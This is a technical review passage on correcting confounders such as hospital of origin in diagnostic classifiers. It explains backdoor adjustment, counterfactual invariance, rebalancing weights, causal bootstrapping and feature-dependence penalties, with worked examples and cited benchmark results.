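*Building Robust Text Classification Models under Provenance Shift* (Ding, 2024) extended the comparison to three datasets: the social-history notes, hate speech, and messages from two mental-health sources labelled for distorted thinking such as catastrophising. Ding trained models with positive cases five times as common in one source as in the other, and also with the sources reversed. The table gives the average AUPRC for logistic regression.

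| Text representation | Association in the test data | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word indicators | same as in training | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Word indicators | reversed | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Sentence-BERT | same as in training | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Sentence-BERT | reversed | 0.72 | 0.82 |

The cost when nothing changes is larger here than in the Twitter experiment, and almost as large as the gain when the association reverses.

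Adjustment can also overcorrect. In one of the two mental-health settings, the unadjusted Sentence-BERT classifier scored 0.83 with the training association and 0.71 with the reverse. After adjustment it scored 0.63 and 0.87, so it still depended on the source, but in the opposite direction.

A stronger model without adjustment sometimes does just as well. On the social-history notes with the association reversed, a Llama 2 model that Ding fine-tuned on the task scored 0.96 and 0.95 without adjustment, while adjusted logistic regression on word indicators scored 0.94 and 0.95. But averaged over all three datasets, the unadjusted Llama 2 scored 0.74 under reversal, below both adjusted versions of logistic regression. Ding did not extend backdoor adjustment to neural networks or test it on medical images, leaving both to future work.

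### Missing and mismeasured confounders

Developers can fit P(y|x, z) only if someone recorded z. Recording only some of the confounders may not be enough. For example, adjusting for the hospital alone leaves open any backdoor path that passes through age but not through the hospital.

Adjusting for more confounders soon leaves too little data for each combination of their values. Ten yes-or-no confounders have 1,024 possible combinations, and a dataset of a few thousand patients will contain few or no cases of many of them. Landeiro and Culotta suggest estimating P(z) as if the confounders were independent, or by modelling them in pairs. Both shortcuts rely on assumptions that may be false, and neither supplies the missing examples needed to estimate P(y|x, z).

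Errors in a recorded confounder weaken the adjustment. Suppose one in ten hospital labels in the running example is randomly wrong. The scanner mark still helps predict the true hospital, even after adjustment for the recorded one. For an image without the sign, the adjusted estimate is 0.43 with the mark and 0.11 without it, but the correct value is 0.36 in both cases. Ordinary training gives 0.53 and 0.05, so adjustment removes only about a third of the mark's influence.

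Landeiro and Culotta (2017), in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, measured this effect by adding errors to the gender labels in their Twitter data. With correct labels, adjustment raised F1 from 0.79 to 0.85 on test data where gender mattered less than in training. The gain shrank as the errors increased. The standard deviation of F1 across shifts was 0.028 with correct labels and 0.062 with 20% of the labels wrong.

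They also proposed a remedy for confounders that nobody recorded but a second classifier can predict with some error. Random errors make the correlation r′ between the label and the predicted confounder weaker than the true correlation r. The method estimates r as

$$\hat{r} = r' \sqrt{1 + \frac{V_e}{V_z}}$$

where V_z is the variance of the confounder and V_e the variance of the errors. It then changes individual predictions of the confounder until their correlation with the label is close to this estimate, and applies backdoor adjustment as usual. In some settings, this worked about as well as knowing the confounder. It still requires training data in which someone has recorded the confounder, though these can come from different people.

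### Adjusting for mediators and colliders

The backdoor criterion rules out consequences of X because adjusting for one can create errors that were not there before.

A mediator is a variable on the causal path between two others. In the chain pneumonia → fluid in the lung → white patch on the X-ray, the patch is useful only because it indicates fluid. Once the fluid is known, the patch adds no information about pneumonia, so P(y|x, z) = P(y|z) for every image. If a developer adjusts for a recorded measurement of the fluid, the adjusted estimate is the sum of P(y|z)P(z) over z, which equals the overall rate of pneumonia. The classifier is then useless because it gives every patient the same estimate.

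Adjusting for a collider can instead create an association. In the town of 1,000 people where pneumonia and hip fractures each affect 10%, independently, let the hospital now admit only 90% of the people with either condition. The risk of pneumonia is 10% with or without a fracture. Adjusting for admission leaves it at 10% for people with a fracture but gives 18% for people without one:

$$0.171 \times 1 + 0.829 \times \frac{9}{819} \approx 0.18.$$

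Here 0.171 is the share of the town that the hospital admits. Everyone admitted without a fracture has pneumonia, as do 9 of the 819 people without a fracture who stay at home. The adjusted classifier would treat a hip fracture as evidence against pneumonia. Admission is associated with both conditions, so a developer who chose variables by correlation alone could easily mistake it for a confounder.

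### Images that reveal their hospital

For every image, the adjustment formula uses the probability of disease at every hospital. Assessing an image from hospital A therefore requires an estimate of how often patients at hospital B with the same kind of image have the disease. The data can provide this estimate only if there is overlap, meaning that each kind of image occurs at each hospital. The running example has overlap, because 10% of A's images lack the scanner mark and 10% of B's images have it.

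Suppose instead that the mark appears on all of A's images and none of B's. The training data then contain no marked image from B, so they cannot determine P(disease | sign, mark, B). A classifier will still produce a number for it, but only by extrapolating. Two very different rules fit the training data equally well:

- A rule that uses the sign and the recorded hospital gives 0.64 with the sign and 0.36 without it after averaging. Its accuracy is 80% under all three patterns of disease rates.
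- A rule that uses the sign and the mark ignores the recorded hospital, so averaging over hospitals changes nothing. It gives 0.69 for an image from A without the sign and 0.31 for an image from B with it. It therefore follows the mark, and its accuracy is 90% on data like the training data but 10% if the disease rates swap.

The formula gives no reason to prefer either rule. In logistic regression, the L2 penalty and a large v push the model towards the first, but only if few features reveal the confounder. With 1,000 such features, v would have to exceed 222 for them to carry less than 1% of the hospital's effect. Medical images are likely to be a hard case, since most regions of a chest X-ray can reveal the hospital. A deep network also learns its own features, so the developer cannot count them in advance.

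Text can present the same difficulty when a deep network processes it. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, put backdoor adjustment inside BERT, a pretrained language network, and trained the whole network on each task. They tested it on data in which the association between label and confounder was reversed, and measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and confounder where the network did worst.

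| Task | Confounder | Ordinary training | Backdoor adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse in social-history notes | source of the note | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| Death in hospital | patient's sex | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Hate speech | source of the text | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Toxic online comments | mention of Black people | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Logical relation between two sentences | fiction or not | 0.36 | 0.33 |

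The large loss in the first row occurred on the same collection of notes where adjustment had helped logistic regression. The comparison is uneven, because Tan and colleagues tuned the settings for ordinary training but used default settings for adjustment. Tuning probably does not explain the loss, however, because ordinary training scored 0.85 on the notes with default settings and a slightly different way of selecting cases for each training step.

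Tan and colleagues left the method out of their main comparison, saying that its designers had not intended it for networks trained this way. It may have performed poorly because the default settings included no penalty on large weights. Without such a penalty, nothing in training favors using the recorded source over the traces of it in the text.

Backdoor adjustment fails when the confounder determines the label in the training data. Landeiro and Culotta encountered this when they used speeches to predict whether Canadian members of parliament were Liberals or Conservatives, with membership of the governing party as the confounder. The Liberals governed during the parliament used for training, so every Liberal was in government and every Conservative in opposition. The probability of being a Liberal was therefore 1 in government and 0 in opposition, whatever the person said. The formula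 averages these two values, so everybody gets the same estimate. A medical dataset has this problem if all its COVID-19 images come from one source and all its negative images from another.

The test data came from a later parliament, in which the Conservatives governed. Landeiro and Culotta gradually added members of that parliament to the training data. With only five added, adjustment was less accurate than discarding cases until party was unrelated to being in government. Adjustment became the more accurate method once they had added 58.

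## What adjustment means when the disease causes the image

Backdoor adjustment uses a formula for P(y|do(x)), the probability of y after an intervention sets X to x. In diagnosis, X is the image and Y is the disease, and changing the image does not change whether the patient has the disease. It is therefore unclear what the formula estimates when developers apply it to a diagnostic classifier, or why they should trust the result.

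### The objection

The argument against a causal reading runs in three steps.

1. The disease causes the image. Castro and colleagues give a simple test of direction: if digitally editing the image beforehand could have changed the annotation, the image causes the annotation. Erasing a tumour from a scan would not change the laboratory's biopsy result, so here the arrow runs from disease to image.
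2. The intervention do(x) deletes every arrow into the image, including the one from the disease. Setting the image to x leaves the disease as it was.
3. P(disease|do(x)) is therefore equal to P(disease) for every image x. A classifier that gives every patient the overall disease rate cannot diagnose anyone.

In the running example, half of all patients are ill, so the probability of disease after setting the image from outside is always 0.50. The backdoor formula instead gave 0.64 for an image with the true sign and 0.36 for one without it, because the example violates the backdoor criterion. The arrow from disease to image is itself a backdoor path, since it points into the image. Conditioning on the hospital cannot block this path because no variable lies between the disease and the image on it.

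*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) had already argued that the direction of prediction affects which tasks are easy. Papers on medical images do not always keep track of this direction. *Instrumental Variable Learning for Chest X-ray Classification* (2023) describes causal methods as a way to find "which pixel is the true cause of the disease", but pixels do not cause disease. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Chest X-ray Image Classification*, avoid this problem by defining Y as the network's prediction, which image features do cause. But P(Y|do(X)) then describes how the network responds to its own features, which does not by itself establish anything about patients.

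A developer who wants to keep the formula can change what Y stands for, give up the causal reading, or restate the goal.

### Y as a reader's label

Some labels are effects of the image. Castro and colleagues contrast the biopsy with a routine skin examination, in which a doctor labels the lesion benign, suspicious or malignant by looking at it, so editing the image could change the label.

In *Causal Transportability for Visual Recognition*, Mao, Xia and colleagues (2022) use a causal graph in which the image causes the label, because a person looks at the image to assign it, and unrecorded concepts influence both. They prove that P(Y|do(X)) stays the same in a new setting where images arise differently, provided that the labelling process and the distribution of the concepts do not change. Under the same conditions, P(Y|X) can change. They also prove that images and labels alone do not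 determine P(Y|do(X)), so estimating it takes further assumptions.

With this kind of label, the 0.64 has a proper causal meaning. Suppose readers see only the image but know how common the disease is at their own hospital. When an image has the true sign, readers at A report disease 97.3% of the time and readers at B 30.8% of the time. If someone sends such an image to one of the two hospitals at random, the chance of a positive report is 0.64.

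That number predicts what readers will write, not how many patients are ill. Castro and colleagues note that a model trained on tumour outlines drawn by radiologists learns to replicate the annotation process. The defence also fails for many labels taken from radiology reports, because a radiologist who has seen the patient's blood tests creates the path image ← disease → blood test → label, which conditioning on the hospital does not block. The defence does not apply to biopsies and laboratory tests, which are usually the most reliable labels.

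### The formula as a device for prediction

Landeiro and Culotta draw no causal conclusions from their method, and they caption their diagram of text classification as a non-causal graph. They concede in a footnote that the label arguably generates the text, but they model P(Y|X) because classifiers of that type make fewer errors when training data are plentiful.

This position is consistent, but it gives up the proof that came with the do notation, so the method needs some other justification. Bayes' rule supplies one for cases like the running example. Let π_z be the disease rate at hospital z, and let

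$$L(s) = \frac{P(s \mid \text{disease})}{P(s \mid \text{healthy})}$$

measure how strongly a finding s points to disease. If the scanner mark depends only on the hospital and the finding only on the disease, then

$$P(\text{disease} \mid s, \text{mark}, z) = \frac{\pi_z L(s)}{\pi_z L(s) + 1 - \pi_z}.$$

The mark has cancelled out. Each hospital's estimate rises with L(s), so an average with fixed weights does too. The adjusted classifier therefore ranks patients in the same order as a classifier based on the finding alone. If the disease looks different at different hospitals, L depends on z and this argument no longer holds.

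A classifier can rank patients correctly and still make wrong decisions. Suppose the disease rates are 50% at A and 1% at B, and the sign is the same as before. The adjusted estimate for a patient with the sign is (0.80 + 0.04)/2 = 0.42. If both hospitals had the overall disease rate, 25.5%, then 58% of patients with the sign would be ill, but the adjusted classifier, with a cut-off of 0.5, would call all of them healthy. Without the causal proof, developers have to judge the adjustment by its results, which in tests by Ding and colleagues depended on which way the disease rates shifted.

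### Predicting in a population without the link

Developers can also define the goal, without any intervention on the image, as finding the classifier that would predict best in a population where diagnosis and confounder are not associated.

Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, make this precise. They consider all populations that share the same disease rate and the same way of producing images, and differ only in how the confounder is distributed among the sick and the healthy. In one of these, which they call the unconfounded distribution, the confounder is equally distributed in both groups. They assume that:

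- the diagnosis and the confounder both affect the image, but neither causes the other;
- the diagnosis affects the image only through certain signs, and these can be fully recovered from the image;
- every combination of diagnosis and confounder occurs in the training data.

Under these assumptions, they prove that the best predictor for the unconfounded distribution uses only the signs. Its average loss is the same in every population of the family, and no other predictor with that property has a lower loss.

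In the running example, this predictor gives a different probability from the backdoor average.

| Quantity | Image with the sign | Image without the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of disease after setting the image from outside | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Backdoor average | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Probability of disease where disease and hospital are unlinked | 0.80 | 0.20 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the last two rows lead to the same decisions and the same 80% accuracy. They differ in calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual disease rates. When half the patients are ill, the sign is present in 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy, so 80% of the patients with the sign are ill. This holds whether the disease rates at the two hospitals are 90% and 10%, equal or swapped, so the 0.64 is wrong in all three populations. Its cross-entropy loss is 0.56, compared with 0.50 for the calibrated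 probabilities. A doctor who relies on it and treats only patients above a 70% risk would leave untreated a group in which 80% are ill.

The backdoor average is too low because it removes the link between the sign and the hospital along with the influence of the scanner mark. In the training data, 74% of patients with the sign are at hospital A, since the sign indicates disease and most sick patients are there. Weighting the hospitals accordingly gives 0.74 × 0.973 + 0.26 × 0.308 = 0.80, but the backdoor formula weights them equally. Since the ranking is right, developers could correct the probabilities afterwards with labelled patients from the population where they will use the classifier.

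Removing the link between the diagnosis and the confounder is not always enough. In *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) consider inputs that mix the two. In their example, one input equals the label minus the confounder, plus noise. This input rises with the label when the label and confounder are unrelated, but falls with the label if the confounder rises twice as fast as the label. The brightness of a lung on an X-ray could be such an input, because both fluid and a scanner's contrast settings can whiten it. A classifier trained on data without that link would learn to treat brightness as evidence of fluid. At a hospital where bright images mostly come from healthy patients, it could then do worse than a classifier that ignores the image.

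Puli and colleagues therefore also require the classifier to use only a summary of the image, chosen so that once the summary is known, the confounder adds no information about the diagnosis in the unlinked population. In the example, adding a second input, equal to the label plus the confounder, to the first cancels the confounder. They prove that predictions from such a summary never do worse than predicting the overall disease rate for everyone, however the link changes. Makar and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming the signs are recoverable.

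### Counterfactual invariance

Because the disease causes the image, intervening on the image cannot change the disease. One can still ask how changing the hospital would change the image, such as what the same patient's X-ray would have looked like on the other hospital's scanner. *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment as an alternative to linear residualization* (2020) takes this approach with linear models. It estimates how much the diagnosis and the confounder each contribute to the inputs, then subtracts the confounder's part. This requires the confounder to be recorded for new patients too.

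Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn the question into a requirement on the classifier. Let X(z) be the input that would have occurred if the confounder had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'.$$

In the running example, moving a patient to the other hospital can change the scanner mark but not the sign. Any rule that uses only the sign is invariant. One such rule outputs 0.64 and 0.36, and another outputs 0.80 and 0.20. The second has the lowest training loss of all the invariant rules.

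Ordinary data don't include the same scan from both scanners, so Veitch and colleagues derive a consequence of invariance that developers can test. Let W be the part of the input that the confounder does not affect. An invariant predictor is a function of W alone, so any independence between W and the confounder also holds between the predictor and the confounder. The causal graph determines which independence holds.

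| Graph | Path between W and the confounder Z | What invariance implies |
|---|---|---|
| Anticausal | W ← Y ← common cause → Z | f(X) is independent of Z given Y |
| Causal, with confounding | W → Y ← common cause → Z | f(X) is independent of Z |
| Causal, with selection | W → Y → inclusion ← Z | f(X) is independent of Z given Y, if the association is purely spurious |

Conditioning on the diagnosis blocks the chain in the anticausal graph. In the confounded causal graph, the label is a collider, so the path is already blocked. In the last row, selection at inclusion opens the path, and conditioning on the label closes it again. "Purely spurious" means that once Z is known, W contains all the input's information about Y.

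The running example illustrates the anticausal condition. A classifier that follows the sign gives a positive result to 74% of patients at A and 26% at B, so its output depends on the hospital. But at both hospitals, it gives a positive result to 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones.

Enforcing the wrong independence can make a classifier much less accurate. The disease rates at the two hospitals are 90% and 10%, so no classifier could do well if it had to give positive results equally often at both. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that, under this constraint, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in their disease rates. Here the sum would be at least 80%, so average accuracy across the two hospitals could not exceed 60%, even if every image showed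 perfectly whether the patient had the disease.

Veitch and colleagues found the same pattern in text. They attached meaningless suffixes to "the" and "and" in clothing reviews, made the suffix correlate with the star rating, and trained BERT to predict the rating. The task is anticausal because the review is written to explain the rating. When training encouraged predictions to be independent of the suffix given the rating, swapping the suffix changed only 1.4% of predictions. Encouraging outright independence reduced this to 2.8% at best, and enforcing it strongly greatly lowered accuracy. In another anticausal task, which used real reviews with sentiment as the confounder, encouraging outright independence made predictions more sensitive to swapped adjectives.

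Outright independence is not necessarily the right choice when image readers assign the labels. The causal graph has no association between W and the confounder, but if A has more sick patients than B, true signs of disease are more common at A no matter who assigns the labels. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure discards too much information when W and the confounder share a common cause.

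Passing the independence test does not prove invariance either. Suppose a classifier reports disease at hospital A when a harmless rib variant is present, and at hospital B when it is absent. If half of the sick patients and half of the healthy patients at each hospital have the variant, the classifier passes both tests. Yet moving any patient to the other hospital would reverse that patient's result. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that no set of independence conditions limits how often such reversals occur.

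They also prove that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant predictor can use only variables that the confounder does not affect. If it affects all of them, the predictor must give everyone the same output. This is a serious problem for images because a scanner can alter every pixel. The running example avoids it by treating the sign as a separate input, but a real network must reconstruct the sign from pixels the scanner has changed. Fawkes and Evans do not settle how far the result extends beyond discrete models. The review experiments suggest that a predictor can be approximately invariant, at least when the confounder changes only a few words.

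### When invariance carries over to a new hospital

Veitch and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the invariant predictor with the lowest training loss also has the lowest loss of any invariant predictor in the new population. The loss must be cross-entropy or squared error. The two populations must have the same causal graph and the same overall disease rate, and they may differ only in the confounding or selection that links diagnosis and confounder.

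For anticausal tasks, nothing more is needed, and the proof is short. The best invariant predictor is

$$P(Y \mid W) = \frac{P(W \mid Y)\,P(Y)}{\sum_y P(W \mid y)\,P(y)}.$$

P(W|Y) stays the same because the confounder does not affect W, and P(Y) stays the same by assumption. This is why 0.80 remained correct when the disease rates swapped. Causal tasks require further conditions. The association must be purely spurious, and either there must be no confounding, or there must be no selection and the effect of W on the label must add to the effect of the common cause.

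If only 10% of patients at a new hospital are ill, 31% rather than 80% of those with the sign have the disease. The classifier would still rank patients correctly, but the hospital would have to correct the predicted probabilities.

The theorem compares invariant predictors only with each other, and a predictor that is not invariant may be better everywhere. Suppose a type of nodule occurs only in sick patients and is visible only on one hospital's sharper scanner. A visible nodule always proves disease, but an invariant classifier has to ignore it because its visibility depends on the scanner. Veitch and colleagues prove that the invariant predictor has the best worst-case performance if the association is purely spurious and there is overlap, meaning here that no value of the confounder completely determines the diagnosis.

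### Confounders that are also risk factors

When a confounder such as age also contributes to the disease, part of its association with the diagnosis is causal and will persist in new hospitals. Makar and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that neither variable causes the other. Veitch and colleagues also have no arrow from confounder to diagnosis in their graphs. Adding one would make the definition of invariance far too strict. Making a patient younger might prevent the disease and remove its signs from the image, so a classifier required to be invariant to every effect of age could not use those signs.

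Requiring only that the classifier use the signs but ignore age still discards useful information. Suppose that a disease affects 30% of older and 5% of younger patients, that the two groups are the same size, and that the sign from the running example is equally reliable in both. Of the patients with the sign, 63% of the older and 17% of the younger are ill. A classifier that ignores age assigns them all a risk of 46%, which is correct on average but understates the risk for older patients and greatly overstates it for younger ones. Petersen and colleagues point out more generally that, except in special cases, a risk score cannot both be independent of the group given the diagnosis and be calibrated within each group.

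They add that one diagnosis can cover different degrees of illness. If sick patients in one group tend to have more advanced disease, forcing the network's internal features to have the same distribution in both groups makes it represent mild cases in one group like severe cases in the other.

A more precise approach would block only some of the paths from the risk factor to the image. For sex, these paths run through body shape, tissue, organ size and how the disease presents, and someone has to decide which of them the classifier may use. This approach would require a correct causal graph and usually data on every variable in it. Petersen and colleagues knew of no work that had applied it to medical images.

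If the risk factor is on record, developers can instead separate the evidence in the image from the disease rate:

$$\text{odds of disease} = L(s) \times \text{odds of disease at the patient's age}.$$

The true sign has L = 4. For an older patient, the odds before the scan are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 1.71, which is the 63% probability above. Developers can take the disease rate at each age from the population where doctors will use the classifier, rather than from the training data. This is useful when the association between age and disease in the training data is partly real and partly an artefact, as when developers pool X-rays of children from one hospital with X-rays of adults from another. The method needs reliable disease rates for each age, and the sign must be equally strong evidence of disease at every age. That may not be true in brain scans, because normal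 ageing also shrinks the brain.

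## Rebalancing the data and penalising dependence on the confounder

When a confounder such as the hospital is linked to the diagnosis in the training data, developers would ideally train on data in which the two are unrelated. They seldom have such data, but they can approximate it by changing how much each training case counts, a technique known as rebalancing. They can also leave the data unchanged and add a penalty to the loss when the network's features carry information about the confounder. Both approaches need a record of the confounder for the training cases but not for new patients.

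### Weights that unlink diagnosis and confounder

In the training data, a case with image x, diagnosis y and confounder z has probability P(y, z)P(x|y, z). In a population with the same disease rate and the same mix of hospitals, but no link between the two, its probability would be P(y)P(z)P(x|y, z). Dividing the second by the first gives the weight for each case:

$$w(y,z) = \frac{P(y)\,P(z)}{P(y,z)}$$

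With enough data, minimising the weighted average loss gives the same result as ordinary training on the unlinked population. P(x|y, z) cancels out of the weights, so developers can calculate them by counting the cases in each group, without modelling the images.

In the running example, the disease rates are 90% at hospital A and 10% at B. For 1,000 training images, the weights are as follows.

| Group | Images | Weight | Weighted count |
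|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, hospital A | 450 | 0.56 | 250 |
| Healthy, hospital A | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| Sick, hospital B | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| Healthy, hospital B | 450 | 0.56 | 250 |

After weighting, half of the sick and half of the healthy patients have the scanner mark, so the mark no longer helps predict the disease. The true sign is still present in 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy. The best estimate of the probability of disease is therefore 0.80 with the sign and 0.20 without it, whether or not the image has the mark. Unlike the backdoor averages, these are the correct probabilities for the unlinked population.

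Weighting reduces precision, because half of the total weight now rests on 100 of the 1,000 images. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is 360 here. The weighted data give roughly the precision of 360 equally weighted images, or 36% of the original number. If the disease rates at two hospitals of equal size are p and 1 − p, this percentage is 4p(1 − p). It falls to 19% when p is 95% and to 4% when p is 99%. When p is 100%, the rare groups are empty, and weighting cannot make up for the missing images.

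Developers can also copy images from the rare groups (oversampling) or discard images from the common ones (undersampling). In the example, oversampling uses each rare image nine times and produces 1,800 images, while undersampling leaves 200. The copies add no new patients, so the network still trains on images from only 50 healthy people from hospital A. Puli and colleagues cite evidence that undersampling makes networks more robust than weighting does.

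One reason may be that weights can lose their effect in a deep network. A network with millions of parameters can often fit every training case, including the rare ones, by memorising details of individual images. The loss on each case is then close to zero, so multiplying it by 5 or by 0.56 makes little difference. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found across a range of networks and datasets that weights influenced the networks early in training, but that this influence faded with further passes through the data. An L2 penalty on large parameters restored some of it, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal values. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not.

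Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explained the effect mathematically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, and *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) models the early phase of training, when the weights still matter. Developers who rely on weights therefore have reason to stop training early.

### Causal bootstrapping

Rebalancing also follows from an adjustment formula, provided that the intervention is on the disease and not on the image. Little and Badawy (2019), in *Causal bootstrapping*, start from P(x|do(y)), the distribution of images that would result from setting the diagnosis from outside. This intervention keeps the arrow from disease to image, so it suits anticausal tasks. If the hospital blocks every backdoor path between disease and image, then

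$$P(x \mid do(y)) = \sum_z P(x \mid y, z)\,P(z).$$

Little and Badawy draw a new training set from the existing images, which avoids the difficulty of modelling the distribution of whole images. For each diagnosis y, they sample with replacement from the patients who have it, choosing patient i with probability proportional to 1/P(y|zᵢ). In the running example, this weight is 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1 for a sick patient at A and 1/0.1 = 10 for one at B. The weights are in the same one-to-nine ratio as before, so causal bootstrapping and rebalancing produce the same mix of patients when the confounder is recorded.

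The procedure can also turn other adjustment formulas into sampling weights. Front-door adjustment, for example, uses a recorded mediator M in place of a recorded confounder. The weight for drawing patient i's image as an example of diagnosis y is then proportional to P(mᵢ|y)/P(mᵢ|yᵢ). Developers can also choose how common each diagnosis is in the new data. According to *Mechanism Learning* (2024), keeping the original shares avoids a further shift, but equal shares may work better when one diagnosis is rare.

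Little and Badawy tested the method on voice recordings of people with and without Parkinson's disease. The recordings came from three experiments in different countries and languages, with unequal numbers from each. They trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on nine features of the voice. Without correction, accuracy was 90% on test data with the same confounding but 57% on data without it, so most of the apparent skill had come from recognising which experiment a recording belonged to. After causal bootstrapping, accuracy was 73% on the confounded data and 69% on the unconfounded data.

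Because bootstrapping repeats images, copies of one image could end up in both the training and the test set. A network that memorised the image would then look better than it is. Little and Badawy recommend separating the two sets so that they share no original case.

In *Pulling Up by the Causal Bootstraps* (2021), Gowda, Zhang and colleagues applied the method to deep networks. They pooled chest X-rays from a Boston hospital and from Stanford so that 95% of the images showing atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, came from one hospital and 95% of the images without it came from the other. They then measured AUROC on images with no link between hospital and atelectasis, on images with the link reversed, and on images from a third source, the NIH.

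| Training method | Unlinked | Reversed | NIH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1% | 9.1% | 64.3% |
| Hospital added as an input | 59.3% | 7.5% | not tested |
| Oversampling | 74.3% | 75.6% | 74.6% |
| Causal bootstrapping | 73.0% | 72.8% | 74.0% |

Oversampling and causal bootstrapping performed about equally well, as their matching weights would suggest. Giving the network each image's hospital of origin did not help, because this method does not average over the hospitals as backdoor adjustment does. The gain of about 10 points on the NIH images is encouraging, since neither method had access to them in training. But that gain is relative to a network that the researchers deliberately trained on very confounded data. Gowda and colleagues also varied the task and found that networks trained in the ordinary way relied more on the confounder when the disease was harder to recognise.

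### What the penalties compute

A dependence penalty changes what the network learns from each case. The network minimises

$$\text{loss on the diagnosis} + \lambda \times \text{dependence on the confounder},$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is too small, the network ignores the penalty, and if it is too large, the network may give up signs of the disease as well.

Adversarial training measures dependence with a second classifier, the adversary, which tries to predict the confounder from the network's features. The adversary learns to make its own loss small, while the main network minimises

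$$L_{\text{diagnosis}} - \lambda L_{\text{confounder}}$$

and so learns features from which the adversary predicts badly. In practice, the program reverses the sign of the adversary's gradient before passing it back to the main network. The weakness is that the features only have to defeat this particular adversary. If it is too simple or has not kept up with the main network, another classifier may still be able to read the hospital from the features.

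Other methods split the features into f_Y, which predicts the diagnosis, and f_Z, which predicts the confounder. They add a penalty that grows with the dependence between the two.

To compute distance correlation, the program calculates how far apart each pair of images in a training batch is in f_Y and in f_Z. It then centres both sets of distances and measures how strongly they vary together. For a whole population, the result is 0 only if f_Y and f_Z are independent, so it also captures nonlinear dependence. In training, however, the program has to estimate it from one batch at a time. If 95% of the images have the usual combination of diagnosis and confounder, a batch of 50 contains only about two or three exceptions from which the network could learn to separate the two.

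Mutual information, which dataset audits also use, is likewise 0 only if the two parts are independent. It is hard to calculate for continuous features, so a method called MINE (mutual information neural estimation) trains another network, T, to estimate it. T receives real pairs, in which f_Y and f_Z come from the same image, and shuffled pairs, in which they come from different images. It learns to give higher outputs to the real pairs, and

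$$\text{MI}(f_Y, f_Z) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[T] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[e^{T}\big].$$

The right-hand side is only a lower bound, so if T is poorly trained, the estimate can be low even when the dependence is strong. T also has to keep learning as the features change, which makes training slow.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much two distributions differ. It is the largest difference between the two distributions in the average value of any function from a chosen class. With a suitable class of functions, the MMD is 0 only if the distributions are identical. Makar and colleagues penalise the MMD between the features of patients who have one value of the confounder and those of patients who have the other. A network can have a low MMD on the training cases but not on new ones, so they discard every candidate model whose MMD on held-out data is significantly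 different from zero, then choose the most accurate of the rest.

All these penalties can make the diagnosis less accurate when it remains correlated with the confounder in the data. In the running example, even a classifier that follows only the true sign gives more positive results at A than at B, so a penalty on that difference discourages use of the sign. After rebalancing, the sign is equally common at both hospitals, and the penalty no longer has this effect. Makar and colleagues therefore combine the penalty with rebalancing weights. They prove that the penalty without the weights gives biased results, and they add the penalty because weighting alone gives unstable ones. For anticausal tasks, developers can instead apply the penalty separately within each diagnosis, as Veitch and colleagues do.

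The combination can also work without a hospital label. Puli and colleagues pooled X-rays from the same two collections as Gowda and colleagues, with 90% of the pneumonia images from one and 90% of the healthy images from the other. They used the four-pixel border of each small image as the confounder, since it shows traces of the scanner but not the lungs. They trained networks to predict pneumonia from this border and used the resulting estimates of P(y|z) to calculate the weights. Each case's weight came from a network that had not trained on that case, because a network that had memorised it would give a misleading probability. They also penalised mutual information between the border and the combination of diagnosis and features, because rebalancing alone can fail when a feature mixes disease and confounder.

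With the link reversed, accuracy was 61%, up from 37% with ordinary training but still not far from the 50% that guessing would give. A variant that generated artificial images instead of weighting real ones reached only 41%.

### Müller and Berens's benchmark

Sarah Müller and Philipp Berens of the University of Tübingen compared rebalancing with all four penalties in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, which appeared in February 2026. They used three datasets:

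- handwritten digits, where the task was to separate 0–4 from 5–9 and the confounder was thin or thick writing;
- chest X-rays, where the task was to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and the confounder was the patient's sex;
- optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans of the retina, where the task was to detect drusen, which are small deposits under the retina, and the confounder was an artificial filter that imitated image noise.

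They selected the training images so that 95% had matching values of diagnosis and confounder, while each value on its own was about equally common. They used small networks, with three convolutional layers for the digits and ResNet18, a standard image network, without pretraining for the medical images. Each network reduced an image to four numbers, two for the diagnosis and two for the confounder, except in adversarial training, which used all four together.

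Müller and Berens trained each method five times on different splits of the data. They tested it on the original test images, a balanced set, and an inverted set in which 95% of the images had the combinations that were rare in training. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Method | Digits, inverted | X-rays, balanced | X-rays, inverted | Retina, balanced | Retina, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
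| Ordinary training | 88% | 79% | 46% | 92% | 74% |
| Rebalancing | 97% | 88% | 84% | 96% | 90% |
| Adversarial | 96% | 83% | 64% | 97% | 93% |
| Adversarial + rebalancing | 96% | 85% | 72% | 97% | 92% |
| Distance correlation | 92% | 79% | 49% | 95% | 88% |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 98% | 88% | 85% | 99% | 98% |
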